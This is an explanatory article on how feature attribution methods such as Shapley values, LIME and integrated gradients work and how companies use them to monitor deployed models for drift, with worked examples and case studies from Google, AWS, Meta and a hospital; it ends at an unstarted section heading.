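# Using Feature Attributions to Monitor Deployed Models and Explain Predictions to Users

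## What is a feature attribution, and how is one computed?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a score for its share in that prediction. Such a model is a function that developers fit to past cases and then apply to new ones. It takes a list of inputs, called features, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. Its output for one case is a prediction, such as a credit score, the probability of a disease or the next word of a text. Organisations use the scores to monitor deployed models, to tell people why a model made a decision, and to check whether a model relies on inputs that will prove unreliable.

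Explaining a simple model takes no special method. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) starts with the linear model, a weighted sum in which anyone can read a feature's role from its single weight. The most widely used models today are deep neural networks and collections of decision trees. Their predictions involve too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from the parameters.

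An attribution also needs a baseline, which is a reference input or reference population to compare the case with. An income of 35,000, for example, helps or hurts an application only relative to some other income. Attribution scores divide up the difference between the prediction for the case and the prediction for the baseline.

### A loan score as an example

Suppose that a lender computes a score from three features:

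score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands) − 3 × debt ratio (in per cent) + 10 × years in job

The average applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and 5 years in the job, and scores 420. Another applicant has an income of 35, a debt ratio of 50 and 2 years in the job, and scores 310. If the average applicant is the baseline, the second applicant's attributions have to account for the difference of −110 between the two scores.

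| Feature | Average applicant | This applicant | Difference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 35 | −5 | 4 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 50 | +20 | −3 | −60 |
| Years in job | 5 | 2 | −3 | 10 | −30 |
| Score | 420 | 310 | | | −110 |

Each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. The debt ratio accounts for more than half of the shortfall. The simpler method of multiplying each weight by the raw value amounts to a comparison with zero, as Chen and colleagues point out. Income would then get an attribution of +140, although the applicant earns less than average.

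### Shapley values

In the loan model, the effect of one feature never depends on the others, so there is only one sensible way to split the gap. In most models, features interact, which makes it harder to decide how to split it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂. Both features equal 1 in the case at hand and 0 in the baseline, so the prediction is 1 and the baseline prediction is 0. If x₁ changes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0. Changing x₂ then raises the output to 1, so x₂ seems to deserve all the credit. If x₂ changes first, x₁ seems to deserve all the credit instead.

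The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this form in 1953, for players who have to share the proceeds of a joint game. His solution averages over the orders. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the prediction over all orders in which features can be added, and in the multiplication example each feature gets ½. For feature i out of a set N of d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

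where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The right-hand bracket is therefore the effect of adding feature i to the set S, and the left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The debt ratio in the loan example has four such sets. The empty set has a weight of ⅓, income alone ⅙, years in job alone ⅙, and the two together ⅓. Adding the debt ratio lowers the score by 60 in all four cases, so its Shapley value is −60. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight in the model times its distance from the mean, as in the table.

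Much of the later use of attributions depends on two properties of this formula. First, the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, a property called efficiency or completeness. Second, a feature scores zero if it never changes v, whichever other features are present. Shapley proved that no other formula has both properties while also giving interchangeable players equal scores and, when two games are added together, giving each player the sum of its scores in the two games.

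Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already explained individual predictions along these lines, but the approach spread under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They defined a class of explanations that consist of a constant plus one term per feature, and showed that Shapley values are the only member of the class with a set of desirable properties. SHAP now names both a family of methods and a software package.

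Shapley values take too long to compute exactly when a model has many features. With d features, the formula needs the model's output for 2ᵈ sets, which is more than a million for 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. One way to approximate the values is to average over a random sample of feature orders. Another is KernelSHAP, proposed by Lundberg and Lee, which removes random sets of features, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted linear regression to them. The regression's coefficients estimate the Shapley values, and would equal them exactly if it covered every possible set. Both methods work for any model, but they are slow and leave some noise in the scores.

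For tree models, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) presented an exact algorithm, TreeSHAP, in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Its running time depends on the number of trees, their leaves and their depth, not on the number of feature sets. For a dataset that followed patients with chronic kidney disease and had 333 features, they estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions, and more than three years to score pairs of features as well. TreeSHAP's speed matters for monitoring, which requires attributions for a whole stream of predictions.

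### Ablation, LIME and integrated gradients

Feature ablation, the simplest method, replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the change. Resetting the loan applicant's debt ratio to its baseline of 30 raises the score from 310 to 370, so the attribution is −60. For images, researchers cover one patch at a time, which is called occlusion. The method takes one extra run per feature or patch. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a single term of the Shapley formula, the one in which the feature comes last. Because it leaves out the other terms, its scores may not sum to the gap. In the multiplication example, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to twice the gap. If the model returned the larger of the two features instead, removing either one would change nothing, and both would score zero.

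LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates the model near one case with a simpler model. The software makes many variants of the case by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each variant, weights the variants by their closeness to the original, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the results. These coefficients are the attributions. Explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 variants took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. The paper also applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post assigned weight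 to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME's attributions need not sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline, and they depend on how the software makes and weights the variants.

Integrated gradients suits neural networks, for which software can readily compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the move from a baseline of 0 produced the entire output. Their method therefore accumulates gradients along the straight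 line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores again sum to the gap. For images the baseline can be a black picture, and for text it can be a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network, whereas a single order in the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four new uniqueness results, each under a different set of axioms.

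Two sound methods can still divide the same change in a model's output differently. Take a model that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state the baseline and the other choices behind them.

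### Two ways of removing a feature

The choice that affects Shapley values most is often how to define v(S). Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The loan example used the average applicant's value. More often, the software draws replacement values from past cases, runs the model with each and averages the outputs.

Interventional removal draws values for the removed features without regard to the features that stay. To remove the debt ratio of an applicant who earns 35, it uses the debt ratios of all applicants. Conditional removal uses only the debt ratios of applicants who also earn 35. The interventional version is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] and the conditional version is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where X is a random case from the population and R is the set of removed features. The two versions give the same result if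 the features are independent. Otherwise, they can differ a great deal.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ is a copy of x₁, and both equal 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. When both equal 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of +0.5 to divide between the two features.

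| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0 | +0.25 |

The difference comes from the third row. Knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁, so conditional removal assigns credit to x₂ even though the model doesn't use it to make the prediction.

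Janzing and colleagues regard that result as an error. They argue that an attribution concerns the inputs as they enter the computer, where one can set x₂ to any value without changing x₁, however closely the two are correlated in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct one. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favored conditional expectations because interventional removal runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as the input (1, 0) in the copy example. A more complicated model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its output on them may be arbitrary.

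For Chen and colleagues, the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores describe the function the model computes, so they suit an engineer looking for a fault. Conditional scores show what information the prediction depends on, and can reveal that a model draws on a protected characteristic through features that correlate with it. They can also give high importance to a feature the model doesn't use. In a model that predicted mortality without body mass index, conditional Shapley values still ranked that index as important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because few people in a dataset, if any, will share an exact value such as a height of 5.879 feet. Analysts therefore usually have to fit a further model to estimate the conditional averages, and its errors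 affect the scores.

Scores sum to the gap under both kinds of removal, but Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that only interventional removal guarantees a score of zero for an unused feature. The loan applicant's scores of −20, −60 and −30 are interventional, and conditional scores would differ if income and debt ratio were correlated. TreeSHAP offers an interventional version and one that approximates conditional removal, so a chart labeled "SHAP values" could show either.

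### From one prediction to a model in service

To describe a whole model, analysts compute attributions for many predictions and summarise them as global importance, often the mean of the absolute values. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. A second loan applicant with an income of 45, a debt ratio of 10 and 8 years in the job would get attributions of +20, +60 and +30, while the first got −20, −60 and −30. The plain averages are all zero, but the mean absolute values are 20, 60 and 30. Even a mean of absolute values can hide a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues examined many individual attributions from a mortality model together and identified risk factors that were rare in the US population but had large effects.

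After a model is deployed, the data it receives may drift away from its training data. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Mougan Navarro gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of coughs. It learns from recordings made in quiet hospital rooms, then receives phone recordings with background noise and uneven starts. Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. During the pandemic, for example, a city-centre apartment could lose much of its value even though nothing about the apartment had changed. A lender would face covariate shift if a recession lowered applicants' incomes but people with the same figures still repaid as before, and concept shift if higher interest rates made a debt ratio of 50 riskier than before.

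An analyst can check a model by comparing its predictions with labels, the true outcomes, but labels may be late or missing. A borrower may take years to repay or default, and the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Mougan Navarro adds that the labels that do arrive are often a biased sample. Without labels, an analyst can still detect covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones. Concept shift is harder to detect because identifying it depends on labelled data. Attributions require only the model, its inputs and a baseline, so they are available as soon as the model makes a prediction, which is a large part of their appeal for monitoring.

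### Who uses attributions

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) describes how organisations used explanations in practice, based on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The rest came mostly from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, so the sample leans towards organisations interested in the subject. Among those that did explain their models, feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were the engineers who built the models, and they used attributions mostly to check a model before release.

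One firm that worked with lenders had risk analysts review Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. Decision-makers at the lenders could see these values, but applicants did not. Several organisations withheld explanations from the public because the explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, partly as a result of spurious correlations the models had picked up. Another firm, which analysed video of drivers' faces, found heat maps of single frames useful for tracing false detections of smiles but could not summarise them over 100 million frames. Attributions for pixels are harder to summarise than those for table columns because a pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, while an income column means the same thing in every row.

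The data scientists without such tools wanted help with debugging, audits, monitoring and explanations to customers. Several worried about drift after deployment. One organisation could already measure how much each feature had drifted, and wanted to compare that with "which features are impacting the model a lot".

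## How does a monitoring system turn attributions into an alarm and find the cause?

A feature's attribution depends on both its value and how the model uses it, so an engineer who monitors attributions doesn't have to reconcile separate measures of how far each input has drifted and how much the model relies on it. A monitoring system computes attributions for recent predictions, compares them with attributions from an earlier period, and alerts an engineer when a feature's share in the predictions has changed by more than a set amount. The same attributions can then help the engineer narrow the search for the cause.

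### From live predictions to an alarm

The system first samples live predictions, because attributions take much more computation than the predictions themselves. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* documents a commercial service that does this for models on tabular data. Customers choose what fraction of requests to log and how often to analyse them; by default, the service logs every request and runs every 24 hours. A smaller sample saves money but makes the averages noisier. If the absolute attributions of the debt ratio in the loan example had a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 100 applicants would typically be off by about 4 points, and an average over 10,000 by about 0.4.

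When a model sorts cases into classes, the score for each class has its own attributions, so someone also has to choose which class to explain. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, recommend the class that the model picks for each case, usually the one with the highest score. If only one score matters to the systems that use the model, such as the score for fraud, they consider it reasonable to explain that one every time. When there are many classes, explaining the picked class can make average attributions change just because the mix of cases changes. For example, if a model routes customers' emails and the share about billing doubles, the system will average over more explanations of the class "billing", so the word "invoice" will gain importance even though the model treats each email exactly as before.

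The system next computes the attributions by any of the usual methods and summarises them for each feature, usually as a mean of absolute values. It then needs a reference period for comparison. Google's service can compare live attributions with those for the training data, and Google calls a difference between them training-serving skew. It can also compare them with attributions from earlier live use, which requires no training data, and Google calls a change there prediction drift. The reference period is separate from the baseline used to compute each attribution. The live and reference attributions must use the same baseline, or a change of baseline will look like a change in the model's inputs.

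The last step is to set a threshold for raising an alarm. For raw inputs, Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives a default threshold of 0.3 for the distance between a feature's live and reference distributions, which applies to every feature unless the customer sets another value. A threshold that one feature rarely crosses can still produce frequent alerts when a model has many features. If each of 1,000 features had a 1% chance of crossing its threshold on an ordinary day, an engineer would receive about ten false alarms daily.

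### Google's measure: the change in mean absolute attribution

Taly and Sato considered several ways to compare two sets of attributions. One was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and another was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For Google's service they describe a simpler choice:

Dᵢ = | mean of |φᵢ| in live use − mean of |φᵢ| in the reference period |

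where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The result has the same units as the prediction, so an engineer can read it as an effect on the score.

For the two loan applicants in the earlier example, the mean absolute attributions were 20 for income, 60 for the debt ratio and 30 for years in the job. Suppose one applicant's debt ratio fails to arrive, and the lender's software fills in the average value of 30. The debt ratio then contributes nothing to that applicant's score, and its mean absolute attribution falls from 60 to 30. Dᵢ is 30 points for the debt ratio and zero for the other features. Dᵢ is in the same units as the score, so the threshold has to suit the model. An alarm set at 0.3 would go off constantly for this loan score, but would miss all but very large changes for a model that outputs a probability.

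Taly and Sato give three reasons to monitor attributions as well as raw inputs. The first is that an input's drift does not show how much it affects predictions. A large drift in an input the model barely uses can matter less than a small change in an important one, which can alter every prediction. The second is that no single measure of input drift works for numbers, categories, images and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an item such as a word or a user), whereas attributions are always numbers. The third is that an engineer can add up the attributions of all the numbers in an embedding and track the total like any other feature.

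Their third reason is that monitoring usually examines one input at a time, so it misses changes in how two inputs occur together. Suppose that, in the model that multiplies two features, both have a baseline of zero and each equals 1 in half the cases. If the features are independent, both equal 1 in a quarter of cases. Each feature's attribution is ½ in those cases and 0 in the others, so its mean is 0.125. If the features later become copies of each other, both equal 1 in half the cases and the mean attribution doubles to 0.25. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, so a monitor that examined the inputs separately would not detect the change. Monitoring attributions loses this advantage in a model without interactions, such as the loan score, because each feature's attribution depends only on its own value.

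Because attributions are additive, an engineer can also monitor groups of related features. Google Cloud gives the example of a lending model with the features "grade", "sub_grade" and "purpose", where adding the three attributions gives a single figure for the type of loan. A group total is useful after retraining, when a model may shift its reliance from one feature to a near-duplicate without any real change in the information it uses.

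Taking absolute values can hide a fault, however. Suppose every applicant in the reference period had a debt ratio of 10, and a fault then makes every applicant appear to have a ratio of 50. The feature's attribution goes from +60 to −60 for everyone and each score falls by 120 points, but the mean absolute attribution remains 60. Plotting the ordinary mean beside the absolute one would reveal the fault with little extra computation. Taly and Sato warn that accuracy can fall without attribution drift, and vice versa, so they advise monitoring the inputs too.

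### Amazon's measure: the change in ranking

Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose a measure that compares the order of the features. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates it with a hypothetical college admissions model that uses an applicant's SAT score, grade point average (GPA) and class rank.

| Mean attribution | SAT score | GPA | Class rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
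| Live data | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The order has completely reversed. To put a number on the change, AWS uses the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The calculation lists the features in their live order but gives each one its attribution from the training data. It then divides each attribution by a discount that grows with the position in the list, and adds up the results:

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

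Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a(f′ᵢ) is its attribution in the training data. The discounts for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2. In the example, class rank comes first, GPA second and the SAT score third:

DCG = 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.72

The same sum for the original order gives the highest possible value:

iDCG = 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.04

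NDCG is the ratio of the two, 0.72/1.04 = 0.69. Identical rankings give 1, and AWS's software raises an alarm when NDCG falls below 0.90, so this change would trigger one.

Weighting positions by the training attributions makes NDCG more sensitive when an important feature drops in rank than when a minor one does. It also prevents some needless alarms. If the top two features have attributions of 0.51 and 0.50, random variation could easily swap them, but NDCG would hardly change.

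NDCG uses only the order of the live attributions, so it misses two kinds of change. If all three attributions shrink to a tenth of their training values, the order stays the same and NDCG remains at 1, even though the model would now be giving nearly everyone the same prediction. If only the SAT score and GPA change places, NDCG is (0.50/1 + 0.70/1.585 + 0.05/2)/1.04 = 0.93, which also raises no alarm, although the model's leading feature is now second. The next table applies Google's measure to the same three cases. In the last case, the two leading features swap their exact values.

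| Change in live data | NDCG | Alarm below 0.90? | Largest change in a mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed, as in AWS's example | 0.69 | Yes | 0.65 |
| All attributions shrink tenfold | 1.00 | No | 0.63 |
| SAT score and GPA change places | 0.93 | No | 0.20 |

By Google's measure, the tenfold collapse is almost as large a change as the reversal. A ranking measure can also miss a partial failure of the top feature. If a quarter of the SAT scores went missing, for instance, the feature's attribution could drop from 0.70 to 0.51 and it would still rank first. But the ranking measure doesn't depend on the model's units, so one threshold can work for every model. The two measures miss different problems, and a team that already has the attributions can compute both with almost no extra computation.

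### What has become of the two services

On 30 July 2026, Amazon stopped offering new customers the two products used in its alarm: Model Monitor, which runs the comparisons and sends the alerts, and Clarify, which computes the attributions. Existing customers can still use both, but AWS plans no new features. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Clarify computes its attributions with the open-source SHAP package, and AWS now advises customers to run SHAP themselves on a schedule and add the results to their own monitoring.

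AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists seven open-source monitoring set-ups as replacements. Those for ordinary predictive models mainly track the distributions of inputs and, once labels arrive, the quality of predictions, rather than attributions. One of them raises an alert by default when more than 30% of features have drifted, regardless of how important those features are to the model. A team that wants an attribution alarm has to add the SHAP calculation, the comparison and the threshold.

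Google's monitoring service still runs, but it takes its attribution scores from Vertex Explainable AI, which Google Cloud deprecated on 16 March 2026 and will shut down on 16 March 2027. Google suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives. In its documentation, Google still lists attributions among the things that customers can monitor, but does not explain where the scores will come from after the shutdown. Monitoring inputs and predictions does not require Vertex Explainable AI. Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* excludes attribution monitoring for models that a customer runs outside Google's platform.

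Organisations that want this type of monitoring will therefore mostly have to build it. That may suit large technology companies, which built their own systems from the start, better than a small lender. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry works and found that automated, customisable tools were scarce even before these closures.

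### A lost feature at Google

The best-known success of attribution monitoring happened at Google in October 2019, when an alert reached Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users. According to Taly and Sato, one feature, F1, had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, gained importance and made up for F1, and accuracy recovered.

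Another team at Google produced F1. Further investigation showed that an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced its coverage, the share of cases for which the feature has a value. When a value is missing, a model typically receives a default instead. Its prediction is then much the same as it would be without any information about that feature, so the feature's attributions shrink across the whole stream of cases. Retraining helped because the old model relied on a feature that was now mostly missing, and the new model could learn to use the remaining features instead.

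Such changes are easy to overlook because the people who run a model often do not control its inputs. Google Cloud's list of common causes of attribution drift includes new data sources, changes in data logging, seasonal changes in users' behaviour, and updates to other models whose outputs serve as features. These can all happen without anyone changing the model. People still had to discover the migration after the alarm identified the feature.

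Taly and Sato described this case in an announcement of Google's commercial service, and gave no figures for the loss of accuracy or for how often the system had raised false alarms. A count of missing values would also have exposed the fall in F1's coverage. The attributions showed in addition that this gap mattered to the predictions, which is useful to know when a model has hundreds of inputs and some are always partly missing.

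### Meta's search for corrupted features

In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (2024), Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues at Meta tested how well attributions identify the cause of a problem after a separate alarm has gone off. They worked on advertising models that predict whether a user will respond to an item. A company may run hundreds of such models, each with thousands of features, and some models use the outputs of others.

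These models learn continuously from users' responses, which can spread a fault instead of protecting the models from drift. Suppose a corrupted feature makes the model overestimate the appeal of an advertisement. The system shows the advertisement more often, users respond less than predicted, and those responses become training data for the next version of the model. A single bad input changes the labels, and then the relationship between inputs and labels that the model learns. Engineers need to find the bad input before that happens.

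Labels arrive quickly in this setting, so Meta can detect problems without attributions. Its systems divide the number of responses the model predicted by the number that occurred, and flag an anomaly when the ratio is far from 1. An anomaly may come from a corrupted feature, a change in users' behaviour or an infrastructure failure. The attribution method ranks the features by how much their importance has changed, so that an expert knows which to check first.

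#### Computing the scores

The method is feature ablation, which here sets each feature j of each example i to a fixed default. If pᵢ is the original prediction and p̃ᵢⱼ the new one, the attribution is

wᵢⱼ = log(p̃ᵢⱼ / pᵢ) when pᵢ is above a fixed cut-off

wᵢⱼ = log((1 − p̃ᵢⱼ) / (1 − pᵢ)) when it is below

The cut-off turns the prediction into a provisional label, "response" or "no response", which is used in place of the true outcome. The formula then gives the change in the logarithm of the model's probability for that label. Developers typically train such models to minimise the negative log probability of the true label, so the score approximates a feature's effect on the model's error before the true outcome is known.

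Meta's score differs considerably from the relative change in the prediction, which is the standard ablation score in the software that Meta used. If removing a feature raises a prediction from 0.10 to 0.20, the relative score is 1 − 0.20/0.10 = −1, which suggests a large change. Meta's score is log(0.80/0.90) = −0.12, because the predicted probability of a response is still low. If the prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the relative score is only 0.5, but Meta's score is log(0.40/0.80) = −0.69.

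Vishnampet and colleagues chose the defaults to make the two periods comparable. Each numerical feature defaults to its own fixed value, each category to "unknown", and each embedding to a list of zeros. The model is trained with these same defaults in place of missing data. An average over recent data would be a worse baseline for this comparison because it would shift with the time of day and the season, by different amounts for different features. Some features would then seem to gain or lose importance only because their baseline had moved.

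The engineers tried two control periods for comparison with an anomaly, the hour before it and the same hour on the previous day. The previous day gave less noise for features with a strong daily pattern. They used the same saved version of the model for both the anomaly and the control period, and chose one that had not trained on data from either. They ran it on separate hardware in case the fault lay in the machines that served the predictions.

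#### From scores to a list of suspects

To obtain one number per feature, the method multiplies its coverage by its typical effect:

importance = (share of examples with a non-zero score) × (median absolute value of the non-zero scores)

The median limits the influence of a few extreme examples. A median over all examples would be zero for any feature that affects fewer than half of them, so the formula handles coverage separately. A feature that affects 40% of examples with a median effect of 0.05 has an importance of 0.02. If a broken pipeline deletes half of the feature's values at random, its coverage falls to 20% and its importance to 0.01. As with Google's measure, absolute values can hide a change of direction, but the engineers found this uncommon.

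Half of the sample came from all the items for which the model made a prediction, and the other half came from items that users saw, because those become training data. To set the sample size, the engineers repeatedly resampled their data and checked how much each feature's importance varied. They used 10,000 examples for every model, the largest number that any model required. With about 1,000 features and two periods to compare, the method needs roughly 10,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 20 million runs of the model. That is a lot of computation for one investigation, but the runs are independent, so many machines can share them.

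#### The test on eleven faults

The engineers tried the method on ten corruptions simulated on the same data and an eleventh modelled on a real fault. A corrupted feature counted as found if it was among the 30 features whose importance had changed most. For comparison, they also ranked features by the change in their correlation with the predictions, which needs no extra runs of the model. The correlation method did not apply to the eleventh corruption.

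| Type of corruption | Corrupted features | Found by attribution | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values changed (3 cases) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Values replaced with defaults (4 cases) | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Lists of item identifiers damaged (3 cases) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Encoded embeddings damaged (1 case) | 2 | 2 | – |
| Total | 22 | 15 (68%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Attributions found 68% of the corrupted features and correlations found 35%. In the ten cases where both methods were tried, attributions found 13 of the 20 corrupted features (65%) and correlations found 7 (35%). Attributions found at least one corrupted feature in all eleven of their cases, but correlations did so in only five of ten. Vishnampet and colleagues consider finding at least one important because features that fail together usually share a cause, so one of them may be enough to lead an expert to the broken pipeline.

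All seven misses occurred where the engineers had replaced several features' values with defaults at once. In those cases the method overlooked features of little importance, because their attributions were already close to zero and could barely fall further. The engineers found that when a single feature in the lower half of the importance ranking lost all its values, the average prediction changed by 0.12% and no single prediction changed by more than 1%. In one case, where three randomly chosen features lost half of their values, the correlation method found all three and the attribution method found only one.

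An unimportant feature can still cause serious harm if its values become extreme instead of disappearing. In the eleventh case, two features held embeddings from another model, compressed into integers to save space. Dividing those integers by ten made the decoded embeddings about 30,000 times longer and lowered the average prediction by 8.81%. The importance of one feature rose from 0.0029 to 0.6282 and that of the other from 0.0082 to 1.1794, which put them in the top two places on the list. Google Cloud advises its customers to track the most important features, but a team that tracked only those would not have been watching these two. After finding the fault, Meta's engineers made the model rescale such inputs so that a similar corruption would do less damage.

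The test is small, and ten of its eleven faults are artificial. It also measures only how many corrupted features reach the list, not how many unaffected features are listed with them. When a single feature is at fault, a list of 30 contains 29 false leads, but that still leaves an expert far fewer features to check than the full 1,000. The expert also sees how each feature's coverage and rank have changed, and can check where its data come from and what else happened at the time.

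Vishnampet and colleagues then tried to turn the method into a continuous alarm by comparing a moving window of recent examples with an earlier one. The alerts had low precision for corrupted features, because feature importance also shifts when users' behaviour or the labels change, and the system could not easily distinguish these causes. The engineers kept it running anyway because having the scores ready shortens an investigation. For them, attributions were more useful for diagnosing a known problem than for detecting a new one, a less favourable result than the one in the Google story.

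### Attributing the model's error

Where true outcomes are available, an engineer can attribute the model's error instead of its prediction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested this on hospital records in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). They replaced the model's output in the Shapley formula with its loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual duration of an operation. The attributions for a case then sum to its loss minus the average loss the model would have if it kept the same outcome but took its inputs from the reference population. A feature's attribution is negative if using the feature reduced the error and positive if using it increased the error.

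A simple model might predict the length of a procedure from the operating room alone. Procedures in room 6 last 80 minutes, those in room 13 last 160, and the hospital uses the two rooms equally often. For a procedure in room 6, the model predicts 80 and its squared error is zero. If the room were instead drawn at random from the reference population, the model would predict 80 half the time and 160 the other half, so its squared error would average (0 + 80²)/2 = 3,200. The room's loss attribution is therefore 0 − 3,200 = −3,200.

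Suppose that a software update swaps the two room numbers. A 160-minute procedure arrives with the label "room 6", and the model predicts 80 minutes, so the squared error is 80² = 6,400. The squared error would again average 3,200 with a random room, so the loss attribution jumps to +3,200. Attributions for the prediction do not reveal the swap, because "room 6" still lowers the prediction by 40 minutes from the average of 120. The distribution of inputs does not change either, since the two rooms are equally busy.

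Lundberg and colleagues made the same swap with a much larger model, using a dataset of 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained a tree model on the first year of data and applied it to the next three years as if it were in service. Partway through that period, they exchanged the labels of rooms 6 and 13. The fault was not visible in the model's overall error, because the two rooms accounted for a small fraction of all procedures and the extra error was too small to stand out from the usual fluctuations. But on a chart of the loss attributions for room 6, the scores moved clearly from negative to positive at the moment of the swap.

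The charts also exposed two problems that the researchers had not planted. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the loss attribution for general anaesthesia spiked because a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. Nobody had noticed the fault when preparing the data.

The other problem developed slowly. One feature recorded whether a patient was having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat. The feature reduced the model's error at first, but it became less useful over time and eventually increased the error. These procedures had become much shorter after the hospital adopted new equipment and changed its staffing. Attributions for the prediction cannot reveal a concept shift like this one while the model and its inputs stay the same, because they are calculated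 without the outcome.

The hospital study was a simulation on past records, and the researchers knew where to look for the swapped rooms. They presented charts for three of 2,185 features and did not report how many of the others showed movements without a cause. Chance is unlikely to explain the atrial fibrillation trend, because its p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ would remain tiny even after correcting for examining every feature. To build an alarm from such charts, a hospital would still have to choose thresholds and find out how often they produced false alerts.

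Loss attributions also can't be computed until the labels are available. A hospital knows how long an operation took on the day it happens, so its charts can be nearly up to date. A lender learns whether loans are repaid only years later, so its charts would be years out of date. They would also cover only the applicants it accepted.

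## Does a change in attributions show that a model is getting worse?

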